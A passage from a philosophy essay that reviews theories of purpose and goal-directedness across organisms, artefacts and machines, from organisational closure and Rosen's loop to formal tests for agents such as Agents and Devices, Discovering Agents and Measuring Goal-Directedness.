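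A drawback of this account is that purpose depends on what the observer knows. A biochemist with a complete model of the cell's receptors and motors could predict the climb from the model, and she would not need to mention a goal. Ramana welcomes this dependence because, once we fix an observer's knowledge, how much a description saves is objective. But on Chesil Beach in Dorset, the sea has sorted the pebbles so that they get larger from one end to the other. A visitor who doesn't know that waves can do this would find "someone arranged them by size" an excellent way to shorten a description of the beach. We would normally say that the visitor had made a reasonable mistake, not that the beach has a purpose relative to the visitor.

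Wentworth's clearest case is an artificial neural network trained to play the board game Go. The network is a huge list of numbers. Steve asks whether, instead of sending the list, one could send only the network's size and what its trainers optimised it for. Wentworth answers that the numbers would still look quite random to someone who knew this, because training starts from random numbers. The message would have to include that randomness, though Steve thinks it would plausibly still be shorter than the list. Wentworth would also allow programs that pick a good option rather than the best one, since trainers and natural selection rarely find the best.

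The example shows that Wentworth is answering a slightly different question from Flint. From a short description of the network, we can learn what somebody optimised it for, but not whether it is heading towards anything while it plays. The driftwood pile fits Wentworth's account perfectly, yet it isn't heading towards anything. His proposal is therefore closer to an account of function than of goals.

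Compression has some advantages as an account of function. Ramana holds that a hammer has always had the function of a doorstop, since it would work as one. But describing a hammer as a good shape for driving nails explains its hard face and long handle, while "something heavy" explains very little. Compression therefore favours driving nails as the hammer's function, without denying that it could hold a door. It can also handle a malformed heart, because "a pump with this valve missing" is much shorter than a description of the tissue from scratch. Steve wonders, though, whether any of this captures the idea that the heart is *supposed* to pump. A short description can mention that the valve is missing, but it gives no reason to call that a defect rather than just a difference from other hearts.

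## Whether organisms can be described as machines or programs, from 2013

Many philosophers of biology would say that a missing heart valve is a defect because the animal depends on its heart to stay alive and the heart depends on the animal for blood. A thermostat also depends on its metal strip, but it does nothing to feed, repair or replace the strip. If purpose comes from this kind of mutual upkeep, feedback devices and programs are the wrong models for a theory of purpose.

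In *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013), the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson argues against the theory that organisms are machines. He grants that the two are alike in many ways, such as obeying physical laws, turning energy into work, and having parts that operate together towards some end. But a machine works towards the ends of its makers and users, whereas an organism works towards its own. He derives several other differences from this one. For instance, an engineer makes a machine's parts first and then assembles them, but an organism's parts arise as the organism grows. He does not object to anatomists treating the heart as a pump in order to study it.

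This is largely Kant's contrast between the tree and the watch, and its defenders also use it against biologists who describe organisms as programs. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) argue that Mayr's approach overlooks the difference between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose. Natural selection explains how organisms came to look designed without a designer, but it can only begin once organisms are struggling to stay alive, so the explanation presupposes the striving that needed explaining.

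### Parts that keep one another going

*What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2017) proposes an account of what makes an organism's ends its own. It starts from constraints, which channel a process without being used up by it. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an enzyme, which changes the speed of a reaction but comes out of it unaltered. Enzymes do eventually wear out, and a cell needs other enzymes to make new ones. When constraints depend on one another for their upkeep in this way, Mossio and Bich say that the set has closure. The effects of an organism's activity then help to explain why the organism still exists. Mossio and Bich take this to be intrinsic purpose, so the organism's goal is to go on existing, and each part's function is whatever it contributes to that goal.

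The idea resembles Wright's formula, that a thing is there because of what it does, but it concerns how the organism maintains itself now rather than its ancestry. Swampman's heart therefore has a function as soon as it starts keeping him alive.

A cycle of causes is not enough for closure. Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs down rivers back to the sea, but Mossio and Bich deny that this gives the water cycle a purpose. A cloud turns into rain, but it doesn't channel that change as an enzyme channels a reaction. They find a candle flame harder to classify, because its heat melts and draws up the wax that keeps it burning, and they leave such cases open. Jaeger and colleagues exclude flames and hurricanes because neither manufactures its own components.

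The ball and the thermostat lack closure, while the bacterium has it, since its receptors lead it to the food it uses to build new receptors. *Transforming Agency* (2024) reaches the same conclusion using three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, have its own norms, and be a greater source of its interactions with the world than the world is. The bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is a standard example of something that meets all three.

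These conditions apply whether or not anyone designed the thing. If engineers built a robot that made and repaired every part it relied on, it would have a purpose of its own on Mossio and Bich's account, although they think closure is very unlikely outside biology. This answers the question that Kant's examples left open, and it changes the scope objection. The objection is now that computational accounts ignore self-maintenance, which today's machines lack and all organisms have. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) accept that organisms have ends of their own, but warn that this alone will not distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

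### Helmets, Bibles and salmon

Nahas also thinks that organisms have purposes of their own, but he doubts that all their goals serve their continued existence. Salmon swim upriver to spawn, and the effort kills them. People smoke, which shortens their lives, and whistle, which doesn't affect how long they live. Defenders of closure can explain the salmon's behaviour by counting parents and offspring as one continuing organisation, but that doesn't explain why people smoke.

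Some have tried to extend the account by treating actions as habits that sustain themselves, since doing something tends to make it easier to do again. Nahas points out that this gets the goals wrong, because someone who waves at a waiter wants the waiter's attention, not to become better at waving. The goal would also belong to the habit and not to the person. A habit that ran itself in this way would look more like a problem for the person than like an action. Nahas gives the example of alien hand syndrome, in which a hand acts against its owner's will.

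Nahas's main argument concerns artefacts. Suppose a helmet stops a bullet and saves one soldier's life, and a Bible does the same for another soldier. Nahas says that only the helmet had the function of saving a life, because the first soldier wore it to stay alive, whereas the second soldier's wish to stay alive doesn't explain why he was carrying a Bible. An object also doesn't need to be designed for a function to have it. A rock has the function of hammering while somebody uses it to drive in a stake, and loses that function when they throw it away. A screwdriver can have one function for its maker and another for a person opening a tin of paint. In every case, we have to say whose goal the object serves, which is why Nahas puts agents before artefacts.

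This account of what artefacts are *for* is persuasive, and it explains the Bible example better than the rule that anything helpful has a function. But it doesn't show that the torpedo has no goal in the thinner sense. Nahas says that when a goal explains an action, the agent would have used different means in different circumstances, as a carpenter without a hammer might pick up a rock. The torpedo also meets this condition, since it would have turned the other way if the ship had.

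Nahas would deny that the torpedo is an agent, because an agent pursues a way of life, coordinating many goal-directed activities across its life cycle. But he also holds that only agents can have goals, so we would have to know whether something is an agent before we could say which of its activities have goals and identify its way of life. He treats agency as something we observe, much as we see that a rabbit is running away from a dog. That is a sensible place for a biologist to start, but it gives little help in deciding whether Dennett's survival robot is an agent, since the robot coordinates its search for energy, its alliances and its repairs for four centuries.

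### Rosen's closed loop

Some critics think mathematics can distinguish organisms from machines more sharply than self-maintenance does. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that no program could completely model an organism.

He used Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever does the making, as a sculptor does when carving a statue. An organism takes in matter and energy from outside, but Rosen held that everything in it that does the making must itself come from inside. He called this closure to efficient causation. In his model of a cell, it involves three jobs:

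- f, the metabolism, turns food into the cell's materials.
- Φ, the repair system, uses those materials to make f.
- β uses f to make Φ.

Something must then make β, but a fourth component would need a fifth to make it, and so on. Rosen avoided this regress by showing that, under certain mathematical conditions, one of the materials that f produces can act as β. Everything that makes something in the cell is then itself made within the cell.

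Rosen thought that no computer could reproduce this loop. We can specify a machine's parts one at a time and then put them together, and he believed the same was true of any program. But each component of the cell depends on the others for its definition, so we can't fully specify any one of them before the others. He concluded that a program can imitate parts of what an organism does but never all of it.

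The weak step in the argument is the inference that something circular can't be computed. In *A Computable Expression of Closure to Efficient Causation* (2009), Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's closure in the lambda calculus, a notation that the logician Alonzo Church invented in the 1930s. Everything in the lambda calculus is a function, and functions can take other functions, or themselves, as inputs. The notation can express exactly the computations that a Turing machine can perform.

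The lambda calculus has a standard way of dealing with circular definitions. Suppose we have some procedure F and want a Z such that Z = F(Z), so that Z appears in its own definition. Let W be the function that takes any x and returns F(x(x)). If we apply W to itself, we get

W(W) = F(W(W)),

so W(W) is the Z we wanted. The same technique works for several definitions that depend on one another, as f, Φ and β do. It doesn't guarantee that the resulting program will ever stop, but programs that call themselves are commonplace, and there is nothing uncomputable about a circle as such.

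Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, who has refined Rosen's model, points out another difficulty, which he calls the starting problem. If every component needs the others before it can work, none can go first. This matters for explaining the origin of life. It is less of an obstacle for a program, which can start with all its components in memory, much as a new cell starts with the components it received when its parent divided.

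A computer running the lambda expression still isn't closed in Rosen's sense, because the processor does the work and nothing in the model makes or repairs the processor. Searle's remark about simulated lactation applies here as well. But the computer's lack of closure doesn't make the cell impossible to model. Mossio and his co-authors also suggested that closure to efficient causation may not capture everything about living things, and that a richer definition might still be hard to compute.

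Even a perfect model of the cell would not show whether it has purposes, just as a good forecast does not show whether a storm has them. A proof that cells are uncomputable would not help the critic much either. If somebody tossed a fair coin forever, almost certainly no program could generate the resulting sequence, yet the coin would have no goal. Mossio's own work shows that whether organisms are computable and whether they have purposes are separate questions, since he helped to express closure as a computation and later argued that closure gives organisms their purposes.

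### The problem of relevance

Jaeger and colleagues (2024) accept Rosen's conclusion but make their own argument. They say that organisms live in a "large world", where cues are scarce and ambiguous and no list of what might matter could be complete. An algorithm works in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the symbols and what counts as a solution. An organism has to pick out what is relevant before it can solve any problem.

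Jaeger and colleagues doubt that an algorithm could pick out what is relevant to an organism. A search procedure needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a space to search. If another algorithm chose that space, it would need a space of its own to search, and so on without end. They argue that rules of thumb don't avoid this problem, because the agent must recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can apply the right rule. Since organisms do manage to find what is relevant, they conclude that natural agency is not fundamentally computational, and that algorithms and machines have only the purposes that someone imposes on them.

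The argument shows at most that no single procedure identifies what is relevant in every possible situation, and organisms don't do that either. Jaeger and colleagues describe the bacterium's swimming as an evolved automatism with little flexibility and few alternatives, and they note that there is not always food at the top of the gradient. The successes and failures of the bacterium's ancestors determined what it responds to, which stops the regress. But an inherited rule that works in familiar conditions and fails in others is what they elsewhere call a heuristic, and they count heuristics as algorithms.

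They can answer that their claim covers more than one habit, and that a model might describe how the bacterium swims without predicting what its descendants will be able to do after a million years of evolution. That may be right, but we can say where the bacterium is heading now without knowing what its descendants will do.

Jaeger and colleagues also compare their argument with Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Alan Turing proved a similar result about computer programs in 1936. He showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. So if being impossible to predict completely by formal methods were a sign of agency, programs would show that sign too.

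Their argument is stronger when they say that simulating a process doesn't make the process a computation. That distinction separates the weak and strong forms of the algorithmic reply. They also trace motivation to mortality, as Jonas did, but one can accept that without accepting that the bacterium's behaviour is uncomputable.

### Machines that no longer look like clocks

In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), the roboticist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin argue that critics like Nicholson base the usual contrasts between organisms and machines on features that machines happened to have in the past. A clock is rigid and predictable, and its maker understood every part of it, but a robot may be soft, change its behaviour as it learns, and have a body that a program designed by trial and error.

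The xenobots that they and their colleagues described in 2020 are a good example. These are tiny moving bodies that the team built from frog cells, using designs produced by an evolutionary algorithm. People made them for a purpose, but their cells maintain themselves as other frog cells do. It is hard to say whether a xenobot is a machine or an organism, and it may not have to be only one. A sheepdog has purposes of its own as well as one that its breeders gave it.

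This reply works well against the secondary items on Nicholson's list, such as the order in which parts and wholes come into being, but it is much weaker against his main claim. However flexible a learning robot is, it can still depend on a workshop for every replacement part, and the part of the xenobot that maintains itself came from a frog.

### Numbers that sort themselves

Levin has also tried to show that very simple programs have abilities people associate with organisms. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) was inspired by tadpoles, whose facial features move to roughly their correct places as they turn into frogs, even if experimenters have scrambled them. The paper compares this to sorting a list of numbers.

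An ordinary sorting program has a central controller that moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each of 100 numbers, which they called cells, its own rule. Under the "bubble" rule, a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. Under the "insertion" rule, a cell moves left past a larger neighbour once the cells on its left are in order. Under the "selection" rule, a cell tries to swap into the leftmost place, and if the cell there is smaller, it tries the next place to the right.

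All three rules sorted the list. The researchers then damaged some cells so that those cells could no longer move themselves. In some trials other cells could still push a damaged cell aside, and in others it stayed in place. The table gives the average number of cells that were smaller than the cell before them at the end.

| Damaged cells | Bubble, can be pushed | Selection, can be pushed | Bubble, stuck | Selection, stuck |
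|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

The versions without a controller made fewer errors than the traditional versions of the same methods. In this research, a goal is any target state, and "competency" is how well a system can reach that state despite obstacles. By these definitions, the list has a goal and some competency in reaching it.

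The researchers put more weight on what they call delayed gratification, in which the list becomes less sorted for a while before it improves. They measured sortedness as the share of cells that are larger than the cell before them, always counting the first cell. They scored each of these episodes by comparing the later gain with the earlier loss. For the bubble rule, the average score rose from 0.24 with no damaged cells to 0.37 with three. For the insertion rule, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and the selection rule showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues take the rises as evidence that the cells backtrack in response to obstacles rather than at random.

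For the bubble and insertion rules, though, the backtracking depends on how one measures progress. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, three of the four cells count as sorted, so it scores 75 per cent. If the 4 and the 1 swap, the list becomes 2, 1, 4, 3 and scores only 50 per cent. But the same swap reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours, from three to two. Every swap under these two rules exchanges neighbours that are in the wrong order, so by this second measure the list never moves away from its goal.

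The most striking result came when Zhang and colleagues assigned cells to two rules at random and recorded how often a cell's neighbour followed the same rule. The proportion began at about half and had to end there, because the final order depends only on the numbers. In between, cells with the same rule gathered together, although nothing in the rules refers to a cell's type. For bubble and selection cells, the proportion peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where both labels stood for the same rule. For selection and insertion cells, it peaked at 0.69, compared with 0.57.

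The researchers suggest that differences in speed could explain the clusters without any preference for particular neighbours. Selection cells are faster, needing about 1,100 swaps to sort a list where the others need about 2,450, so they reach their places early and sit next to one another until the slower cells catch up. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with many duplicate numbers, so that clusters would not have to break up. Clusters that included selection cells then lasted to the end, while clustering in mixtures of the two slower rules peaked early, as the explanation predicts. Clusters that re-formed after being scattered would be better evidence of a goal.

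Even so, the experiment is useful. No cell detects how well sorted the list is, just as no part of a population detects how well it fits its surroundings, but the list recovers from damage because each cell compares itself with others. An embryo might reach its adult form in a similar way, without anything inside it that represents the adult. The experiment doesn't answer Mossio and Bich's argument, because the cells work around a damaged cell but never repair it.

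### Goals outside the system

In *An Externalist Teleology* (2021), Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea argue that a thing's goal comes from a larger field that guides it, whereas the critics and most of their opponents assume that it must come from inside the thing. The sugar gradient extends well beyond the bacterium, so it can direct the bacterium back wherever it strays. The sound spreading from a ship guides a torpedo in the same way. On this account there is no deep difference between the goals of organisms and those of artefacts, because both depend on something external.

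They are right that an isolated bacterium couldn't find anything. But if two bacteria have different receptors, one can swim towards a chemical while the other swims away from it. The field is the same for both, so it can't be what makes their goals different. The field theory also struggles to explain the woman who goes out for milk when there is none in the shops. Her desire could be the field that guides her, as McShea has suggested for human action, but then the field is inside her, and we still have to explain what a desire is. And if a thing has a goal whenever a larger structure guides it back on course, then the ball in the valley seems to have one.

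### Modelling what has not happened yet

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, look for the difference inside the system again, but without appealing to life or self-repair. They use the free energy principle, which treats a system that keeps itself within certain states as though it were making inferences about its surroundings. Suppose such a system has a model of how its surroundings cause what it senses. For any observation o, its free energy is

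F = D − log₂ P(o).

P(o) is the probability the model gave the observation, so the second part, −log₂ P(o), is large when the observation is surprising. D, which is never negative, measures how far the system's current estimate of the causes is from the best estimate its model and the observation support.

Suppose a dog is lying in the sun. If its model gives such warmth a probability of one in eight, the surprise is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and F is higher if the dog's brain has misjudged why it is warm. The dog can lower F through perception, by correctly registering that the sun has come out, which reduces D to zero. It can also lower F through action, by moving to the shade, where its model gives the temperature a probability of one half and the surprise falls to 1 bit.

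López-Díaz and Gershenson object that this general kind of description can also fit pendulums, power grids and candles, and doesn't show which systems produce their own boundaries. Beni and Friston agree that a cup of tea cooling to room temperature can be said to minimise free energy, and that evolution can too. They still hold that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot", and they distinguish tea and evolution from systems whose models have "temporal depth". Such a system models what *would* happen if it acted in various ways, and favours the action with the lowest expected free energy. A feverish person does this when they take a pill because it should bring the fever down, while the tea only responds to the cold air.

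The proposal supports Mayr's claim that a bird can act purposefully and evolution can't, and it gives a better reason than the presence of a program. It also distinguishes between artefacts. A simple thermostat responds only to the present temperature, but some heating controllers simulate the next day's temperatures under several schedules and choose one of those schedules. By this standard the controller is closer to a person than the thermostat is, although engineers designed both.

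Living things also fall on both sides of the line. Beni and Friston say that a single cell may lack advanced agency, whereas Jaeger and colleagues call the bacterium an anticipatory agent because its inherited responses embody expectations about where food will be. They seem to mean different things by "model". The bacterium's comparison of sugar levels concerns only the past, and no known part of its chemistry predicts what would happen if it swam the other way, so it is fair to say that it doesn't plan. But it still has a goal in the same sense as the thermostat, so temporal depth can't be what gives it that goal.

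Beni and Friston also hedge on whether their agents really plan, writing that the agents "(appear to) engage in planning". If appearing to plan is enough, an inventive enough observer could find deep models in very simple things, as Putnam found a traffic light in a rock. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts would help rule that out. In the heating controller, for example, an engineer can alter the forecast for one schedule and see whether the controller picks another.

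## Mathematical tests for attributing goals to any system, from 2018

Several researchers have mathematically defined an agent, by which they mean a system that pursues goals. Most of them start from Dennett's intentional stance, and they build on the idea that someone who only wants to predict a system, such as a heating controller, hardly needs to know whether it really plans or only appears to. Their definitions mostly ignore what the system is made of and whether anybody designed it, so the same test applies to a bacterium and a torpedo.

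### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining a system that receives inputs and gives outputs. A "device" explanation is a rule that links outputs to inputs. An "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever serves it best. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes's theorem gives

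P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D).

A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over all possible rules.

Suppose a robot comes to 12 junctions and turns left or right at each. It can see only the colour of the wall ahead, which is red at three junctions, green at three, blue at three and yellow at three. It always turns left at red and green and right at blue and yellow, and every turn happens to take it closer to its charger.

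If the robot is an agent, it heads for the charger with some unknown reliability. If every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that all 12 turns take it closer is 1/13. If the robot is a device, it has a separate habit for each colour, also of unknown strength. By the same reasoning, the chance of three left turns out of three at red is 1/4, as it is for the pattern at each of the other three colours, so the chance of all 12 turns is 1/256. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 1/13 ÷ (1/13 + 1/256), or about 95 per cent. The agent explanation is more probable because it has one unknown, while the device explanation has four. If the robot had responded to the colours in the same way but only six of the turns had taken it closer, the chance of those turns under the agent explanation would be 1/12,012, and the probability that it is an agent would be about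 2 per cent.

A thermostat is a less clear case. If we watch one respond correctly to a cold room three times and to a warm room three times, it scores 1/7 as an agent and 1/16 as a device, which gives a 70 per cent probability that it is an agent. This fits the informal judgement of Orseau and colleagues that "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. But after a hundred correct responses of each kind, the probability would be 98 per cent, although we would have learned very little more about the thermostat. The result also depends a good deal on the observer's assumptions, since the probability would not have risen at all if we had assumed from the start that neither agents nor devices make mistakes.

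Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They allowed only four goals, one for each balloon. In their devices, each move depended on the previous move and the contents of the next square, which allows nearly 300 trillion exact rules. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so lower is better, and a one-point difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

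| Path | Score as device | Score as agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
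| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for device |

The roundabout path is better evidence of an agent than the direct one because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. The method attributes the path that changes direction to an agent only if agents are allowed to change goals. Without this, the agent explanation scored 92.1 and lost to the device explanation. The method attributes the random path to a device only because it has to choose between the two explanations, and neither fits.

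The triangle had no goal of its own to reach a balloon, since an experimenter could choose its moves. The method can detect a goal from a path but can't determine whose goal it is, so it doesn't address the objection that the system's goal is borrowed from someone else.

Another difficulty arises when the devices include every possible program, because one of those programs is a planner with a goal written into it. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the length of the planner to the description, so the agent explanation's advantage can never exceed that fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty counts the time devices spend planning and ignores the time agents spend, so nearly everything may look like an agent, and they propose a further penalty on goals. Somebody has to decide how large these penalties are.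 Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

### Beliefs in a machine's states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look at a machine's internal states as well as its behaviour. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true situation is hidden, signals give some information about it, and actions earn rewards. On their definition, a machine solves such a problem if somebody can assign to each of its states a set of probabilities for the hidden situations, in such a way that

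- when an input moves the machine to a new state, the new probabilities are the ones Bayes's theorem gives, and
- the machine's output is always the best action given its current probabilities.

Their example uses a problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden situation is of type 1 rather than type 2. The machine gives output 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. If the number is 0, which represents certainty of type 2, the machine gives output 1, after which the two types are equally likely in Sondik's problem. A signal then arrives that is three times as likely under type 2 as under type 1. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of type 1 is now 0.25, which is also the value that the machine's formula gives for its next state.

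This agreement must hold for every possible input in the problem, which makes the test much stricter than pairing a rock's states with a traffic light's. But the hidden situations and rewards need not exist outside the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo require a machine's beliefs to be consistent but allow them to be false, which is sensible because someone can look for milk in a shop that has none.

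It also makes the test very easy for some machines to pass. If a machine gives the same output whatever happens, we can imagine a problem with only one hidden situation in which that output is always best. A stone, for example, passes the test for a problem in which staying where it is is always best. An animal that weighs evidence well, but only approximately, fails the test for the problem it actually faces, because Biehl and Virgo require exact updating. They present their definition as one example of a possible definition of agency, and suspect that other starting assumptions would lead to different ones.

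### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, worked out how many systems can have goals in a similar sense. They describe a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each output after any sequence of inputs, whether or not the sequence ever occurs. They then connect the system to a teleo-environment, an imagined world that receives the system's outputs, sends it inputs, and at every step also signals either "success" or "no success". The system can't observe this signal. Its goal is to make success happen at least once. If no other policy has a better chance of doing so, the system's policy is optimal, and we can consistently treat the system as if it believed it lived in that world and were trying to succeed there.

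Suppose a thermostat's only inputs are "cold" and "warm", and it always outputs "heat" after "cold" and "off" after "warm". In a world where success is impossible whatever a system does, this policy is optimal because no policy can do better. The policies of a broken thermostat and a rock are optimal there for the same reason, so every system has at least a trivial goal.

A world could send "cold" and "warm" at random and hold a prize draw after each correct response, with a one in ten chance of winning. A single wrong response ends the draws for good. The thermostat never makes a mistake, so it is certain to win eventually. A device whose third response is wrong gets only two draws, so its chance of winning is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. One that makes a random error 5 per cent of the time wins about 66 per cent of the time. Only the thermostat's exact policy is optimal, so this world specifies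 it uniquely. We can construct a world like this for any deterministic system by making success depend on behaving exactly as that system does.

A system that acts at random has no uniquely specifying goal. Suppose a thermostat tosses a coin to decide whether to heat a cold room. If either heating or staying off gives a better chance of success, always choosing that option is better than tossing the coin. If the chances are equal, always heating and never heating are both as good as tossing the coin. So no teleo-environment makes the coin-tossing thermostat the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues conclude that the systems with a uniquely specifying goal are exactly the deterministic ones. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

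In this framework, the beliefs that fit a system's behaviour may differ from those a well-informed observer would hold. Suppose all you want is for one parcel to arrive, and you have sent one that has a 90 per cent chance of having arrived, but you will never hear whether it did. What you do next matters only if that parcel was lost, so you should act as though it was, even though you would be right to bet that it arrived. McGregor and colleagues show that an optimal system can always be treated as updating its beliefs in this way, by Bayes's theorem plus the assumption that it has not yet succeeded.

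The algorithmic reply requires that natural processes can have goals, and this framework assigns one to every natural process we can describe by inputs and outputs. We therefore learn nothing about such a process by learning that it has a goal in this sense. The result is also harder to avoid than Putnam's. Chalmers could dismiss Putnam's rock because it would not have matched the traffic light in other circumstances. His reply doesn't work here because a policy already specifies what the system would do in other circumstances.

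Requiring the goal to specify the system uniquely doesn't help either. A ball in an idealised valley meets this requirement because it always responds to the same push in the same way, so some imagined world specifies its behaviour uniquely, whereas no world does this for the bacterium, which tumbles at random. A test based on uniqueness would therefore attribute a goal to the ball but not to the bacterium, which is nearly the reverse of what such a test should do. McGregor and colleagues don't propose this test, and they regard the theorem as a warning to anyone, including Orseau and colleagues, who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

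Their framework doesn't yet include Dennett's claim that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They doubt that saying a system believes it must do exactly what it does would often help to explain it. This may be because such an explanation doesn't compress the system's behavior. The prize draw's rules have to list every correct response, so describing them takes at least as long as describing the thermostat. By contrast, "It is trying to win at chess" is much shorter than a list of a chess program's responses.

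McGregor and colleagues suspect that the limits of real systems are part of the answer. Suppose a driver succeeds only by taking the second of two identical exits, and can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do. So among drivers with no memory, a goal can single out random behaviour after all. It may also be more natural to say that an animal does the best it can with a small brain than to invent a world in which its mistakes are optimal.

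### Systems that would act differently

Any behaviour is optimal in some imagined world, but an experiment can change the actual effects of a system's actions and show whether it adapts. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A stone that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops water as well as any plug, but would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that the method in *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system actually does, so it might wrongly count such a stone as an agent.

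Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It ends up where it intended 75 per cent of the time, and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If an experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, an agent that wants cheese will head left once it has learned of the change from repeated trials. It will again get the cheese 70 per cent of the time.

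A further experiment can show whether the mouse cares about its position or only about cheese. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of finding cheese the same wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments can identify a system's decisions and goals, assuming, among other things, that every agent always does what is best for its goal.

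A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat machine learning the same way. A trained program usually won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but training it again would produce a different program.

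The same reasoning applies to evolution. Suppose a mutation reverses the effect of a bacterium's internal signal, so that the cell tumbles more when sugar is rising. The cell will drift away from food, and nothing in it will correct the mistake. But if food is scarce, selection over many generations will favour descendants in which a second mutation corrects the reversal. The bacterium therefore passes the test only when its evolutionary history is included in the system, just as the thermostat passes only when its designers are included.

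This definition treats evolved and built things equally, but it conflicts with what most biologists would say, which is that a bacterium has goals and evolution doesn't. Under the definition, an individual bacterium is not an agent, while the evolving population adapts as an agent would, towards leaving descendants.

Including the creation process also changes what the test detects. An electrician who wires a thermostat backwards by mistake would have wired it differently had she known it was backwards, so under the test, she and the thermostat together have the goal of a comfortable room. This goal is what the thermostat is for, rather than what it is heading towards. Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, but they seem to be describing something closer to function.

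More complicated things can pass the test without their makers or ancestors. Dennett's survival robot would look for another source of energy if its usual one stopped working, and Swampman would soon try pulling a door that didn't open when he pushed it. Whether either has a goal doesn't depend on its origin. The objection that a machine's goals are borrowed is therefore much weaker against machines that adapt themselves than against a thermostat, which someone else has to adapt.

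The test still depends on how the experimenter describes the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a variable may count as a decision in one model and not in another. For example, if the model leaves out the real decision, the test may misidentify one of that decision's effects as the decision.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

Kenton's group divides systems into agents and everything else, whereas MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far a system's choices fit a goal. For each achievable level of success at the goal, from the worst to the best, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. They then take the behaviour that best predicts the system's choices and calculate how much better it predicts them than chance does.

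Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse sees it and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to a move towards the cheese. On average, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A coin toss would score ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moved at random would have a goal-directedness of 0, as would anything whose choices couldn't affect the goal.

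A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that perfect avoidance is no more likely to be accidental than perfect pursuit, though they say one could give such cases a minus sign. The sign matters for attributing goals because, without it, a thermostat wired backwards could score as highly for keeping the room comfortable as one that works.

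The measure doesn't exclude the ball either. Suppose a ball starts on the left or right side of a valley and always rolls towards the bottom. If we treat its direction as a choice and reaching the bottom as its goal, it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The ball scores this high because the measure compares predictions based on the goal with a coin toss, whereas Dennett compared them with predictions based on physics. Someone who already knows the slope of the ground can't predict the ball any better by giving it a goal, though a goal still helps a good deal in predicting the mouse.

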